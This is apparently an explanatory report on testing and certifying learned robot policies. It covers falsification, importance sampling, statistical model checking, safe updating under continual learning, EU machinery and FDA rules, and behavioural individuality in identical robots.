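Suppose the cup receives four sideways knocks on its way to the tray, and spills if they add up to more than 8 newtons. Knocks from the left count as positive and knocks from the right as negative. The margin is 8 minus the sum, so knocks of 1, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 newtons leave a margin of 6.5. A search program changes the knocks slightly, runs the simulation again, and keeps any change that reduces the margin. It doesn't need access to the policy's parameters, so the method works for both VLA models and small networks.

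Margins are useful even without a search. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators use them to assess policies they cannot inspect. For each rule, ROVER reports the sum of the margins over all runs, the worst single margin, and the average margin of the runs that broke the rule. If the worst margin is far below that average, the regulator asks for a closer look at unusual cases. In one test, ROVER scored 100 runs of a policy playing the racing game *Mario Kart*. ROVER scores only the runs it receives and does not search for rare ones.

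Researchers can use a video model to search for dangers that are hard to express as a number. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing a hazard, used a language model to filter out unsuitable ones, then used the video model Veo to simulate a robot policy in the rest. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The team set up both scenes with physical props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This check matters because a failure in simulation may come from an error in the simulator. The study gives only examples of unsafe behaviour, so it does not show how often the predictions were right.

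A search that finds no failure does not by itself prove that none exists. Suppose a robot arm drops a mug only if the handle points within a band 0.01 degrees wide. The safety margin is the same at every other angle, so nothing guides the search toward the band. If the search tried 1,000 random angles, the chance that at least one would fall in the band is only about 3%. A reachability proof would have to cover every angle.

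If a robot completes a set of random runs without failing, engineers can put an upper limit on its failure rate. They can't do this with runs from a guided search, because those runs are not a random sample of what the robot will encounter. To claim that a policy rarely fails, they need a separate set of random runs after the search.

### How likely is the failure?

A falsifier may return a failure that will practically never happen. In the example, a single knock of just over 8 newtons spills the cup, and so do four knocks of just over 2 newtons. Suppose each knock follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 newton. The likelihood of a combination is then proportional to

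exp(−(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)/2)

The squares add up to about 64 for the single large knock and about 16 for the four smaller ones, so the four smaller knocks together are roughly 26 billion times as likely, and they are also much more useful to an engineer.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second algorithm, the opponent, to disturb the robot. At each step the opponent chooses a knock and receives a penalty of w²/2, which is larger for less likely knocks. It receives a large bonus if the cup spills. If the run ends without a spill, it receives a further penalty based on the remaining margin, which guides it towards failure. The opponent therefore learns to use four moderate knocks. Engineers first applied the method to software that prevents collisions between aircraft.

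The result is a likely way to fail but not a probability of failure. Importance sampling can supply the probability. Instead of drawing knocks with mean 0, the simulation draws them with mean 2, so that about half of the runs end in a spill. Each spill then receives a weight that corrects for the change:

weight = exp(8 − 2S)

where S is the sum of the four knocks. This is the likelihood of the combination under the original bell curves divided by its likelihood under the shifted ones. A spill with S = 8 counts as 0.00034 of a spill, and one with S = 9 as 0.000045. Runs without a spill count as zero, and the average over all runs estimates the true probability, which is about 3.2 in 100,000.

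Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a typical error of 10%, whereas the shifted sampling needs about 450. But the saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the cup also spills when the knocks add up to less than −8 newtons. The true probability is then twice as high, but runs with a mean of 2 newtons per knock will almost never include such a spill. The estimate will be half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the 450 results.

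The estimated spill rate also depends on the assumed distribution of knocks. If their standard deviation in a real home is 1.25 newtons instead of 1, spills are about 22 times as common. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving software, but that the real distribution of environments is hard to model and modelling errors can bias the result.

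### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, a program runs many random simulations of a system, checks each run against a formal specification, and reports the result along with its statistical error. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) presents this method as an alternative to exploring every state of the system, since there can be too many states to explore.

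*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) makes this check part of training. The algorithm trains a policy on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and possibly some disturbances. To do this, it randomly changes the network's parameters, runs the altered policies, and moves the parameters in the directions that gave better results. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy fails in any of them, the algorithm adds those scenarios to the training set and resumes training. When a check finds no failures, the algorithm stops with a guarantee, at 99% confidence, that the policy violates its specification in at most 1% of scenarios.

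By the failure-free formula, a single test of fixed size would need 459 successful runs for such a guarantee. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci used a sequential procedure that required well over 1,000. They also applied the check, for safety only (such as not falling over), to 25 ready-made policies for four simulated walking and hopping tasks. Nineteen failed, including all four humanoid policies. SMC-ES produced a passing policy for each of the four tasks.

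Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on a single core. Conventional algorithms needed 5 to 20 hours on a computer with one graphics processor.

The certificate allows the humanoid to fall in up to 1% of starts, although Curcio, Mancini and Tronci write that it never falls, whatever its starting state. The 99% confidence applies only to a single check. If the algorithm checks ten policies that should fail, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be almost 10%.

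The certificate covers only the simulator. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) therefore tried the approach on a real drone and a real cart that balances a pole. They began with a small region of starting states where a simple controller is provably stable under a simplified model. Their algorithm then enlarged the region step by step, retraining and rechecking the policy each time. The final region was 6 times the original size for the cart and 224 times for the drone.

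The final policies worked on both machines, even in wind from a powerful fan. The simple controller, despite its mathematical proof, failed to fly the drone in that wind, which its model did not include.

Policies from the first stage did much worse. All four had passed the statistical check for the small region, but three failed in later tests. One could not keep the pole balanced, and neither of the two drone policies completed its course in a second, more realistic simulator. The certificates covered only the small region and the original simulator, so these failures do not contradict them. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a policy is ready for the real world. This is plausible, but four early policies are too few to establish it.

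### Judging success automatically

A person or a program has to decide whether each rollout succeeded. In a conventional simulator, a short program can read the exact position of the cup and check whether it is on the tray. A real robot's camera and a world model provide only images. People can judge success from images, but not for millions of rollouts.

*No Free Checker* compares about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, from human observers and written rules to trained networks and signals inside the policy itself. Judgements that take less time and fewer resources tend to reveal less about whether the robot did the task. For example, a policy's own confidence takes almost no effort to read, but it can be high even when the robot is failing.

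Large vision-language models are often used to judge robots' behaviour because they don't need to be programmed for each task, but some have classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Written rules can also be wrong. One tool that tests whether attacks can make a robot behave unsafely counted 2 of 50 runs as unsafe even though nobody had attacked the robot.

A judge may also be less reliable on generated video than on recorded video. The survey describes a system called GE-Sim 2.0, whose developers tested one judge on both and found it eight percentage points less accurate on generated video, which they attributed to flaws in the generated images. Two other evaluations inside world models, WorldEval and WorldGym, did not measure their judges' errors on generated video.

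Such errors make good policies hard to tell apart. If p is the true success rate, a the share of failures that the judge accepts, and b the share of successes that it rejects, the measured rate is

p · (1 − b) + (1 − p) · a

Suppose 10% of failures are scored as successes (a) and 5% of successes are scored as failures (b). A policy that succeeds 60% of the time then scores 61%, which looks accurate. But policies that succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time score 94.2% and 94.9%, although the first fails ten times as often.

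People can correct the average of the automatic verdicts by judging a random sample of the same runs. The calculation is the same as for real and simulated trials, with the person's verdict replacing the real result and the automatic verdict replacing the simulated one. Astronomers have used this method to classify galaxies, with people labelling a few images and a computer labelling the rest.

For rare failures, people still have to check individual runs. If 10 of 10,000 simulated deliveries end in a scalding, this judge will reject about 9 of them and about 500 harmless deliveries. Someone must then watch about 509 videos to find the 9 scaldings, and will miss the tenth because the judge accepted it.

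## What becomes of an advance check when the robot keeps learning?

A proof or a test applies to a policy with particular parameters. If learning changes those parameters, even slightly, the result guarantees nothing about the new policy.

The robot that approaches a wall shows how this happens. If x is its distance from the wall, its controller outputs −ReLU(x), and each step adds half of that output to x. Suppose learning can adjust one parameter w, so that the output becomes

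u = −w · ReLU(x)

Each step then multiplies the robot's distance from the wall by 1 − 0.5w. The safety proof was for w = 1, which halves the distance at each step. If the robot earns a reward for arriving quickly, practice might raise w to 2.1. The factor is then −0.05, so a robot that starts 2 m away ends its first step 10 cm past the wall. The proof is still correct for the controller with w = 1, but the robot no longer uses that controller.

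Test results lapse in the same way, so frequent updates limit what testing can establish. If a laboratory replaces the cup arm's policy every week and runs one rollout a minute on one arm, it can complete about 10,000 rollouts per version. Even if none fail, it can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,400. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 rollouts without a failure, or about three weeks, and the policy would be replaced before then.

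### On one robot, across a fleet, or in memory

Some robots learn on their own while they work. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a remote-controlled race car practise reaching a goal behind three tyres it had to avoid. The car began with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward by driving the real course.

Silva, Correia and Lyhne Christensen (2017), in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, gave small wheeled robots an hour to learn on board how to do tasks such as gathering in one part of an arena. That was enough for about 120 trials of neural controllers, each lasting 30 seconds, and robots in a group also sent controllers to one another. A check on any one controller could therefore have been out of date half a minute later.

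The makers of a robot fleet can keep the policy frozen between updates, as in the training cycle that Korniak and colleagues describe. One check then covers the software on every robot, but a mistake also reaches every robot. Suppose 1,000 arms carry 100 cups a day each, and an update raises the spill rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The fleet will spill about 100 cups on the first day instead of 10. The makers can get a useful warning with far fewer spills if they send the update to 20 arms first. They can expect two spills from those arms that day, and the old policy would have caused two or more only about 2% of the time.

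A robot can also store memories while its parameters stay frozen. Nguyen and colleagues' VICS-G method does this within a single run when it takes recent attempts into account. A household robot might store the fact that a cupboard door sticks. Its next action then depends on the memory as well as the camera images, so tests with an empty memory do not show what it will do after a year in one kitchen. A proof can account for the memory by treating it as another input and covering every value it can take. The certificate for Corsi and colleagues' small safety module already holds regardless of what the large controller has stored.

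### Forgetting on a frozen lake

Retraining can remove a safe behaviour that nobody meant to change. A network uses the same parameters for old and new tasks, so training that improves its performance on one task can worsen its performance on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, demonstrated this with Frozen Lake, a simulated game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. They trained a policy on one layout of 16 squares until it made a safe move on every square where a wrong move could lead into a hole. They then retrained it on a layout with the holes in other places and tested it on both. One method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalised changes to parameters that had been important for the first layout. The averages over ten seeds were:

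| Policy | Safe moves on dangerous squares, old layout | Safe runs, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Retraining with EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plain retraining left most of the safe moves intact, but one wrong move on the usual route is enough to end a run in a hole. The policy received a signal identifying the layout, so it had the information to treat the old and new layouts differently. Testing it only on the new layout would have produced a perfect score and missed the failures on the old one.

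The damage was harder to see in a second game, which involved collecting apples and avoiding poisoned ones. After plain retraining, the policy chose wrongly in about 7% of the old task's dangerous situations. Its test runs on that task never reached those situations and were all safe, so repeating the old test would not have revealed the change.

### Checking every update

The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy while it is in use and check each improved version before releasing it. But the check itself may be dangerous if it means running the new policy on a real robot.

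Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid this with a method called Dejavu, which judges a new policy from recordings of the old one. Suppose the cup arm's current policy passes a teapot on the left in half its runs, where it spills 2% of cups, and on the right in the other half, where it spills 10%. A new policy, trained in simulation, would go left 90% of the time. Each recorded run on the left therefore gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each run on the right a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimated spill rate of the new policy is

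0.5 · 1.8 · 2% + 0.5 · 0.2 · 10% = 2.8%

and the new policy has not yet moved the arm. The method works only if the old policy sometimes does whatever the new one would do. Recordings of an arm that always goes left contain no information about the right.

A run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of about 117, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, and its proof assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. If some do, the estimated cost may be too low, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too high. Engineers can look for this problem by checking whether the average capped weight falls below 1.

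Dejavu uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's average cost. It relies on a betting argument like the one behind N-SCORE, so engineers may check the results as often as they like. If the limit is low enough, the new policy replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays, and engineers can judge the next candidate partly on the same recordings.

A long series of updates needs a further precaution because the risk of passing an unsafe one accumulates. If each of 20 unsafe updates has a 5% chance of passing, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dejavu instead divides a single 5% error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. Half of the first 2.5% share, or 1.25%, goes to the first test, and the rest is kept for later candidates in case the first is refused. Each update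 that passes releases the next share. The shares shrink, and a test with a smaller allowance needs more data, so when an update passes, its allowance also carries over to the next test. The chance that an unsafe policy is ever used stays below 5%, however many updates there are, provided the first policy was safe.

A bad simulator does not weaken this guarantee, though it can increase the amount of real data needed. Tangri and Calliess report that tests on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators supported the theory. But "safe" here means that the average cost is below a limit. The guarantee also requires that the robot's surroundings do not change and that the new policy was not trained on, or chosen with, real data from the policy now in use. The last condition rules out the most obvious way for a robot to learn from its recent mistakes, unless its makers keep separate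 data for the test and extend the proof.

### Keeping updates inside a safe region

The robot near the wall is safe for every w from 0 to 2. Once engineers have proved this, no update needs a new proof, because learning can change w freely within that range and software can set any higher value back to 2.

SafeAdapt does the same for a neural network. It first lists every situation in which some action is dangerous, and the actions that are safe there. It then looks for the largest box around the checked parameters, with a separate range for each parameter, in which the policy provably stays safe. The proof uses interval arithmetic, as in reachability analysis, but here the intervals are ranges of parameter values. After each training step, the software moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

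The proof requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any dangerous situation. If three of four actions are safe, the threshold is 75%. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability above 25% and the unsafe action has less than 25%, so a policy that always takes its most probable action will take a safe one.

In both games, SafeAdapt kept the old task safe and did as well on the new task as unrestricted retraining. On a larger lake with 64 squares, it did slightly worse on the new task. EWC's penalty gives weaker protection because a large enough reward can outweigh it, whereas no reward can move a parameter out of the box.

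However, the guarantee covers only the holes in the old layout, and the box may not contain any policy that can do the new task. The method also needs a complete list of dangerous situations, which is easy to write for a lake with 16 squares but impossible for a robot that sees a kitchen through a camera.

### Exploring from what is already safe

A robot may also have to try actions whose effects nobody knows. Much of the work on doing this with a safety guarantee goes back to SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and tries only settings whose safety it can infer from earlier measurements.

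Suppose the cup arm can carry a cup at 0.20 m/s with 4 degrees of tilt to spare before it spills. If the spare tilt changes by at most 50 degrees for each m/s of speed, every speed up to 0.28 m/s must be safe. The arm tries 0.25 m/s and finds 3 degrees to spare, which extends the safe range to 0.31 m/s. When measurements are noisy, the algorithm uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the spare tilt instead of the measured value. It never jumps across an unsafe range of speeds, so it may miss a better speed on the other side. If the true rate of change is 100 degrees per m/s, these speeds are not guaranteed to be safe and the cup may spill.

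Wendl and colleagues note that methods of this kind have worked on real systems but can handle only a few parameters, and usually ignore how one action affects the next. Their own algorithm, SOOPER, is designed for a policy that arrives from a simulator and has to improve in the real world. It keeps a cautious policy in reserve and lets the learning policy act only while

cost so far + γᵗ · C < d

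where d is the permitted total cost of an episode, and C is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the robot takes the proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. The factor γᵗ makes later costs count for less. With d = 10 and a cost so far of 6, the robot may take an action whose discounted future cost is 3, but not one for which it is 5. The estimate C includes a surcharge wherever the robot's learned model of the world is uncertain. As the robot gathers data, the surcharge shrinks and the learning policy gets more freedom.

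Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within d in every episode, including the first. They also prove that the total reward lost through learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The proofs require several assumptions:

- The cautious policy is safe in the real world and under every model of the robot's movement that is still plausible at the start. If the policy comes from a simulator, somebody must know a limit on the sim-to-real gap.
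- The robot's movement, rewards and costs change smoothly with its state and action, at rates no higher than known constants. The movement must also belong to a class of functions whose complexity has a known bound.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step.
- The learned model's margins of error contain the true movement.
- The robot returns to a starting state after each episode.

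The first assumption may be the hardest to meet. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives one way to estimate such a limit from data, with a stated probability that it holds everywhere in the state space. Smoothness is also doubtful when a robot touches objects, since contact can magnify tiny differences.

In practice, SOOPER uses a group of neural networks as its model and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree, so the experiments test the idea without meeting every condition of the theorem. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those of the initial training, and on the real race car in all five repetitions. But the limit applies to an average, so the car could hit a tyre in an occasional run and still comply. A robot in a kitchen needs limits on particular states and a way to learn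 without resets, both of which Wendl and colleagues name as open problems.

### A fixed shield around a changing policy

If a separate component enforces the safety rules, the robot's policy can change without affecting the guarantee. The brake that keeps the cup arm away from people works for any policy, including one the arm learns later. In Corsi and colleagues' architecture, the large controller could keep learning as long as the small safety module stayed frozen.

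Anisimov and colleagues accept that a shield can guarantee safety after unrestricted retraining, but point out that it may hide forgetting. A policy that has forgotten how to avoid people will behave acceptably until the shield fails or a danger arises that its rules don't cover. The makers can watch for this by recording how often the shield intervenes. If it stopped the arm once a day before an update and 20 times a day afterwards, the policy has probably become worse, or its surroundings have changed.

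A runtime monitor whose alarm threshold comes from 50 rollouts of the old policy has no guaranteed false-alarm rate for the updated one, so engineers have to recalibrate it.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It singles out safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", along with machines that have such systems built in. An outside body must assess them, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. This requirement covers only parts that ensure a safety function, so a learned detector that stops an arm when a person approaches could qualify, but a policy that only decides how to pick up a cup would not.

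The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen network counts. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification, argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. The Law Society of Ireland, in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, also reads the wording as covering AI-based safety systems in general. A narrower reading would cover only components that keep learning in use. The European Commission's guide may resolve this. According to IBF Solutions, it was due in the last quarter of 2026, but only draft chapters had appeared by October.

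The regulation allows machines to keep learning in use, within limits. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. These requirements apply to every policy the machine might acquire, so testing the first version cannot show that they are met. A certified region or a fixed shield fits them much better.

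The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. It exempted machinery from direct application of the technical requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms.

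Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EUROGIP replies in effect that the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. Under these requirements, self-evolving systems must keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year, and machines must keep a log of safety software versions for five years. But the data are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so this provision would not directly help the forklift driver. The delay is not limited to machinery, since the amendment sets the same date of August 2028 for AI in the other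 products that the AI Act still covers directly.

### Approving a plan of changes

Since a law changed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. A later update that follows the plan needs no new application.

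For the cup arm, such a plan might allow retraining on new kinds of cup but no change to the brake. It might also require 3,000 rollouts without a failure before each release, which would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. The regulator would approve this procedure without seeing the policies it will produce. If the plan allows the same 5% risk of error for every update, bad versions will eventually get through, so it would need an error budget shared across updates, like Dejavu's.

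The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent procedure, but it makes some allowance for planned changes. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates or increases a risk requiring certain new protective measures. An update the manufacturer planned from the start falls outside this definition, although the machine must still meet the safety requirements. The American system gives the manufacturer more certainty, because the regulator has judged the plan beforehand.

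A plan suits fleet updates best, since the makers can test each version before they send it out. For a robot that changes its own policy every evening in someone's home, the plan would have to include a test that the robot can run without supervision. Robots that learn separately may also diverge, and then each needs its own test.

### Should robots stop learning once they are in use?

Nearly all the evidence about learned robots concerns frozen policies, and a ban on learning after release would keep that evidence relevant. It would also prevent robots from forgetting skills after release or experimenting in people's homes. Makers could still learn from the fleet's recordings and send out a tested update every few months.

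The usual reply is that a frozen robot also goes out of date. Silva and colleagues argue that robots with fixed rules are brittle because they cannot adapt to a new obstacle or a failing motor. They simulated motor faults in several robots at once, and the robots learned to work around them. Robots with a frozen policy would have had to wait for an update, and a fleet-wide update might not suit one robot with a damaged wheel.

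Even when the policy is frozen, a proof about the robot's behaviour can become invalid if its assumptions stop being true. The certificate for the gripper at the table edge assumes a certain braking power, so it no longer holds when the brakes wear, even though the policy's parameters have not changed. The success rate of Google's dice-moving robots also drifted while their learned model stayed the same.

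Even if robots were banned from learning after deployment, engineers would still need to check them repeatedly. But a robot with a frozen policy is easier to check, because engineers can measure the brakes and the lighting without also checking whether the policy has changed. For a robot near people, this is a reason to freeze the safety functions and test every new policy before release. Learning on the robot itself is easiest to justify where a fixed limit makes the worst mistake harmless, as with a slow arm that practises on plastic cups in an empty room.

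## Do identical robots that learn become different individuals?

A thousand robot arms that carry cups may leave the factory with the same policy file and then keep learning in a thousand different kitchens. A year later, one arm may always pass teapots on the left, while another may carry cups more slowly than it used to. Whether such differences make the arms individuals depends on which of several meanings of "individual" is used.

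### Separate, distinguishable, or morally important

Identical robot arms are separate things from the start. Each has its own serial number, and an owner can switch one off without affecting the others. Philosophers call two such arms numerically distinct even if they are qualitatively identical, meaning that they share all their properties except location.

Telling the arms apart by their behaviour requires more. Someone watching recordings with the serial numbers hidden would have to match them to the arms better than chance. Individuality in this sense means stable, repeatable differences in behaviour between robots of the same make, which engineers can measure.

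An individual in the moral sense is one whose interests count for their own sake. Distinctive behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A clock that gains two minutes a day is easy to tell from other clocks, but we have no moral duties to it, and if two animals behaved exactly alike, it would still be wrong to hurt either of them. Measurements of behaviour therefore cannot show whether a robot matters morally. Whether the law should treat it as a person is a separate question. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes designing behavioural differences into groups of robots, and calls these differences "temperament" partly because "personality" might suggest intentions or feelings.

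### Measuring individuality

Biologists measure individuality by repeatability, the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from differences between individuals:

R = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between individuals, and V_within is the variance between repeated measurements of the same individual. If R is 0, knowing which individual is being measured doesn't help predict the result. If R is 1, each individual always gives the same result, and the individuals differ.

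Here are invented delivery times, in seconds, for two small fleets of cup arms:

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet 1 | 14, 16 | 17, 19 | 20, 22 |
| Fleet 2 | 14, 22 | 16, 20 | 17, 19 |

In fleet 1, the two runs of each arm differ by 2 seconds, which gives a variance within arms of 2. The arms' averages are 15, 18 and 21 seconds, and their variance is 9. Some of that variance is due to chance, because even identical arms would have slightly different averages after two runs each. Subtracting half the variance within arms corrects for this and leaves 8. The repeatability is therefore 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. In fleet 2, every arm averages 18 seconds, so the repeatability is 0. Both fleets produced the same six times, so telling them apart requires knowing which arm produced each time.

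Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023), in *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots*, found that real robots can resemble fleet 1. Kilobots are small, simple robots built for experiments with large groups, and they differed from one another without any learning. The researchers programmed them to drive straight, but each robot tended to curve to one side. A single robot's average turn was not zero, and its turns usually varied less than those of the whole group. Across all the robots, the average turn was close to zero with a wide spread, which looks like ordinary noise. The robots also gave different readings of the same light, and their internal clocks ran at slightly different speeds.

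Repeatability alone doesn't show where a difference comes from. If each cup arm always works in its own kitchen, a slow arm may simply have a crowded counter. Engineers can check this by moving the arms between kitchens. They can also swap the policy files of two arms, which has no equivalent in animals. The slowness was learned if it moves with the file, and comes from the body if it stays with the arm.

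### Cloned fish and learning flies

Biologists have tested whether individuality appears even when genes and surroundings are the same. They divided newborn sisters of the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones, into three groups. Some lived alone from birth, some spent their first 7 days with siblings, and some their first 28 days. All the fish received the same food and lived in tanks at the same temperature. At seven weeks, the researchers filmed 94 fish four times each, on alternate days, and measured how far each swam in five minutes.

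Repeatability was about 0.3, even among fish that had lived alone since birth, and time spent with siblings made no clear difference. The cause is unknown. Tiny differences in water, smell or food may have grown through feedback, or the fish may have differed in which genes were active. Their individuality lasted at least through the week of testing, but it is of limited use for prediction. With a repeatability of 0.3, knowing a fish's exact average would reduce the typical forecast error by only about 16%.

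A later experiment tested the effect of learning on more than 5,000 fruit flies from 88 genetic strains, with nearly identical flies within each strain. Each fly walked around its own Y-shaped maze with two blue arms and one green arm. Half the flies received a mild electric shock whenever they were in the green arm. These flies spent 23.3% of their time there, compared with 29.9% for the others.

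The shocks started at the same moment for every fly. A fly in the green arm felt one immediately, while a fly in a blue arm felt nothing until it made a wrong turn. The effect of the starting arm soon faded in flies that never received shocks, but in flies that did, it persisted through many later choices, and it grew in those that learned well despite an initial preference for green.

The researchers then simulated the flies in four ways. The best match came from simulated flies that could learn and had slightly different tendencies from the start, within a range set by their strain. Without learning, the simulation did not reproduce the irregular spread of results among the real flies, but the match was much worse when all the flies of a strain started out the same. Learning therefore added to individuality that was mostly there already. The test ran for about 20 minutes, so nobody knows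 whether the added differences would have lasted until the next day.

### Roles that last only as long as a position

Robots allow a cleaner experiment because their controllers can be identical. In *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003) gave three wheeled robots copies of one neural network. An algorithm had developed the network in simulation by repeatedly altering networks and keeping the best. The robots could sense each other only by infrared light, up to about 30 cm away, and had to travel one metre together without colliding or losing contact.

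The three robots succeeded in all 100 trials, each from a random starting arrangement. They formed a line in which the front robot drove backwards, facing the middle one. The robots had different jobs, and when the researchers removed the rear robot, the other two kept their positions but stopped travelling.

These roles depended on each robot's place in the line, not on any lasting difference inside it. When the researchers picked up the middle robot and turned it round, the line set off in the opposite direction, and the front and rear robots swapped roles. The difference in roles was useful while it lasted, but seeing a robot lead today would give no reason to expect it to lead tomorrow.

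### Roles that robots learn

In Vitanza's *Emergence of Diversity in a Group of Identical Bio-robots* (2015), simulated robots with the same controller competed for the same targets, and each came to specialise in part of the task. Vitanza's doctoral thesis, *Methodologies and Tools for the Emergence of Cooperation in Biorobotics*, describes similar experiments, in which two robots moved around an arena with four coloured targets, only one of which was active at a time. When either robot reached the active target, the next one became active. After the last target, both robots received a reward signal. Each then became more sensitive to the colours it had reached in that round and less sensitive to the others.

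After about 20 rewards, the robots had largely divided the colours between them. One went mainly for blue and yellow, the other for red and violet. Unlike the roles in Quinn and colleagues' line, these preferences were stored inside the robots. Once a robot's sensitivity to a colour fell below a certain level, the robot no longer responded to that colour, even when it was in view.

Such a preference tends to persist, because a robot that ignores red rarely reaches a red target and so is rarely rewarded for it. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern called the hot stove effect, in which someone burned once avoids all stoves and so never finds out that most of them are cold. A stricter test of individuality would be to move the trained robots to a new arena and check whether their preferences persist.

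A designer could have predicted that the robots would specialise, but not always which colours would go together. In one arrangement of the targets, every run ended with the same division of the colours, whichever of five activation orders Vitanza used. In a symmetrical arrangement, half the runs ended with one division and half with another.

Physical robots can also learn different roles. *Adaptive division of labour*, from the Swarm-bots research project (2001 to 2005), describes LEGO robots that searched for objects and brought them back to a nest. Each robot had a probability of leaving the nest in any given second, which it adjusted according to its own successes and failures. The researchers ran ten 40-minute experiments with four robots each. By the end, most robots were either "foragers", which waited less than 24 seconds on average before going out again, or "loafers", which waited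 more than 143 seconds.

Experience was one cause, but the robots' parts also differed slightly, and learning turned these small differences into large differences in behaviour. Some robots were therefore more likely than others to become foragers. The researchers tested this in simulation by giving robots different top speeds, and the faster ones became foragers more often. Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg report in *Division of Labour in a Group of Robots Inspired by Ants' Foraging* that the group selected its best retrievers although no robot had information about its own abilities.

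The group's history also affected its mix of foragers and loafers. One simulated group had few objects to find for an hour, then many for the next hour. It settled into a different mix from a group that had many objects from the start, and both mixes appeared stable.

### Chance, history and habit

Robots can diverge in this way even if nothing about them is random. Two deterministic robots with the same policy and learning algorithm would stay identical if they received the same observations. But two robots cannot stand in the same place, so their cameras record different images and they learn from different data. Small differences between runs can also grow, so the robots may soon have quite different experiences.

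Randomness without learning does not produce individuality. If a robot arm has a frozen policy that passes a teapot on the left or the right with equal probability, the share of left passes over 1,000 runs will almost always be between 47% and 53%. Two arms with this policy will differ in single runs, but their averages will get closer as the runs continue.

The result changes if each arm becomes more likely to repeat choices that worked. The arm starts with one point for each side and chooses each side with a probability proportional to that side's points. After every successful run, it adds a point to the side it chose. If the first run goes left and succeeds, the odds of going left again are 2 to 1. If every run succeeds, then after 1,000 runs any share of left turns from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the chance that the arm goes left less than 40% or more than 60% of the time is about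 80%. By then one more point hardly changes the odds, so the arm's share of left turns stays about the same. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

In this example, the two sides are equally good. If cups spilled more often on the right, the arms would add fewer points for that side, and nearly all of them would end up going left. Learning can therefore make robots more alike as well as more different. Govoni and colleagues consider it unclear whether randomness alone can produce the wide, stable differences found in animals. They also note that trade-offs, such as speed against accuracy, can make many strategies equally good overall. Individuality probably lasts longest where several habits work equally well. This matters for safety because habits that earn the same reward may pose different risks to a person nearby.

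### Copying, resetting and merging

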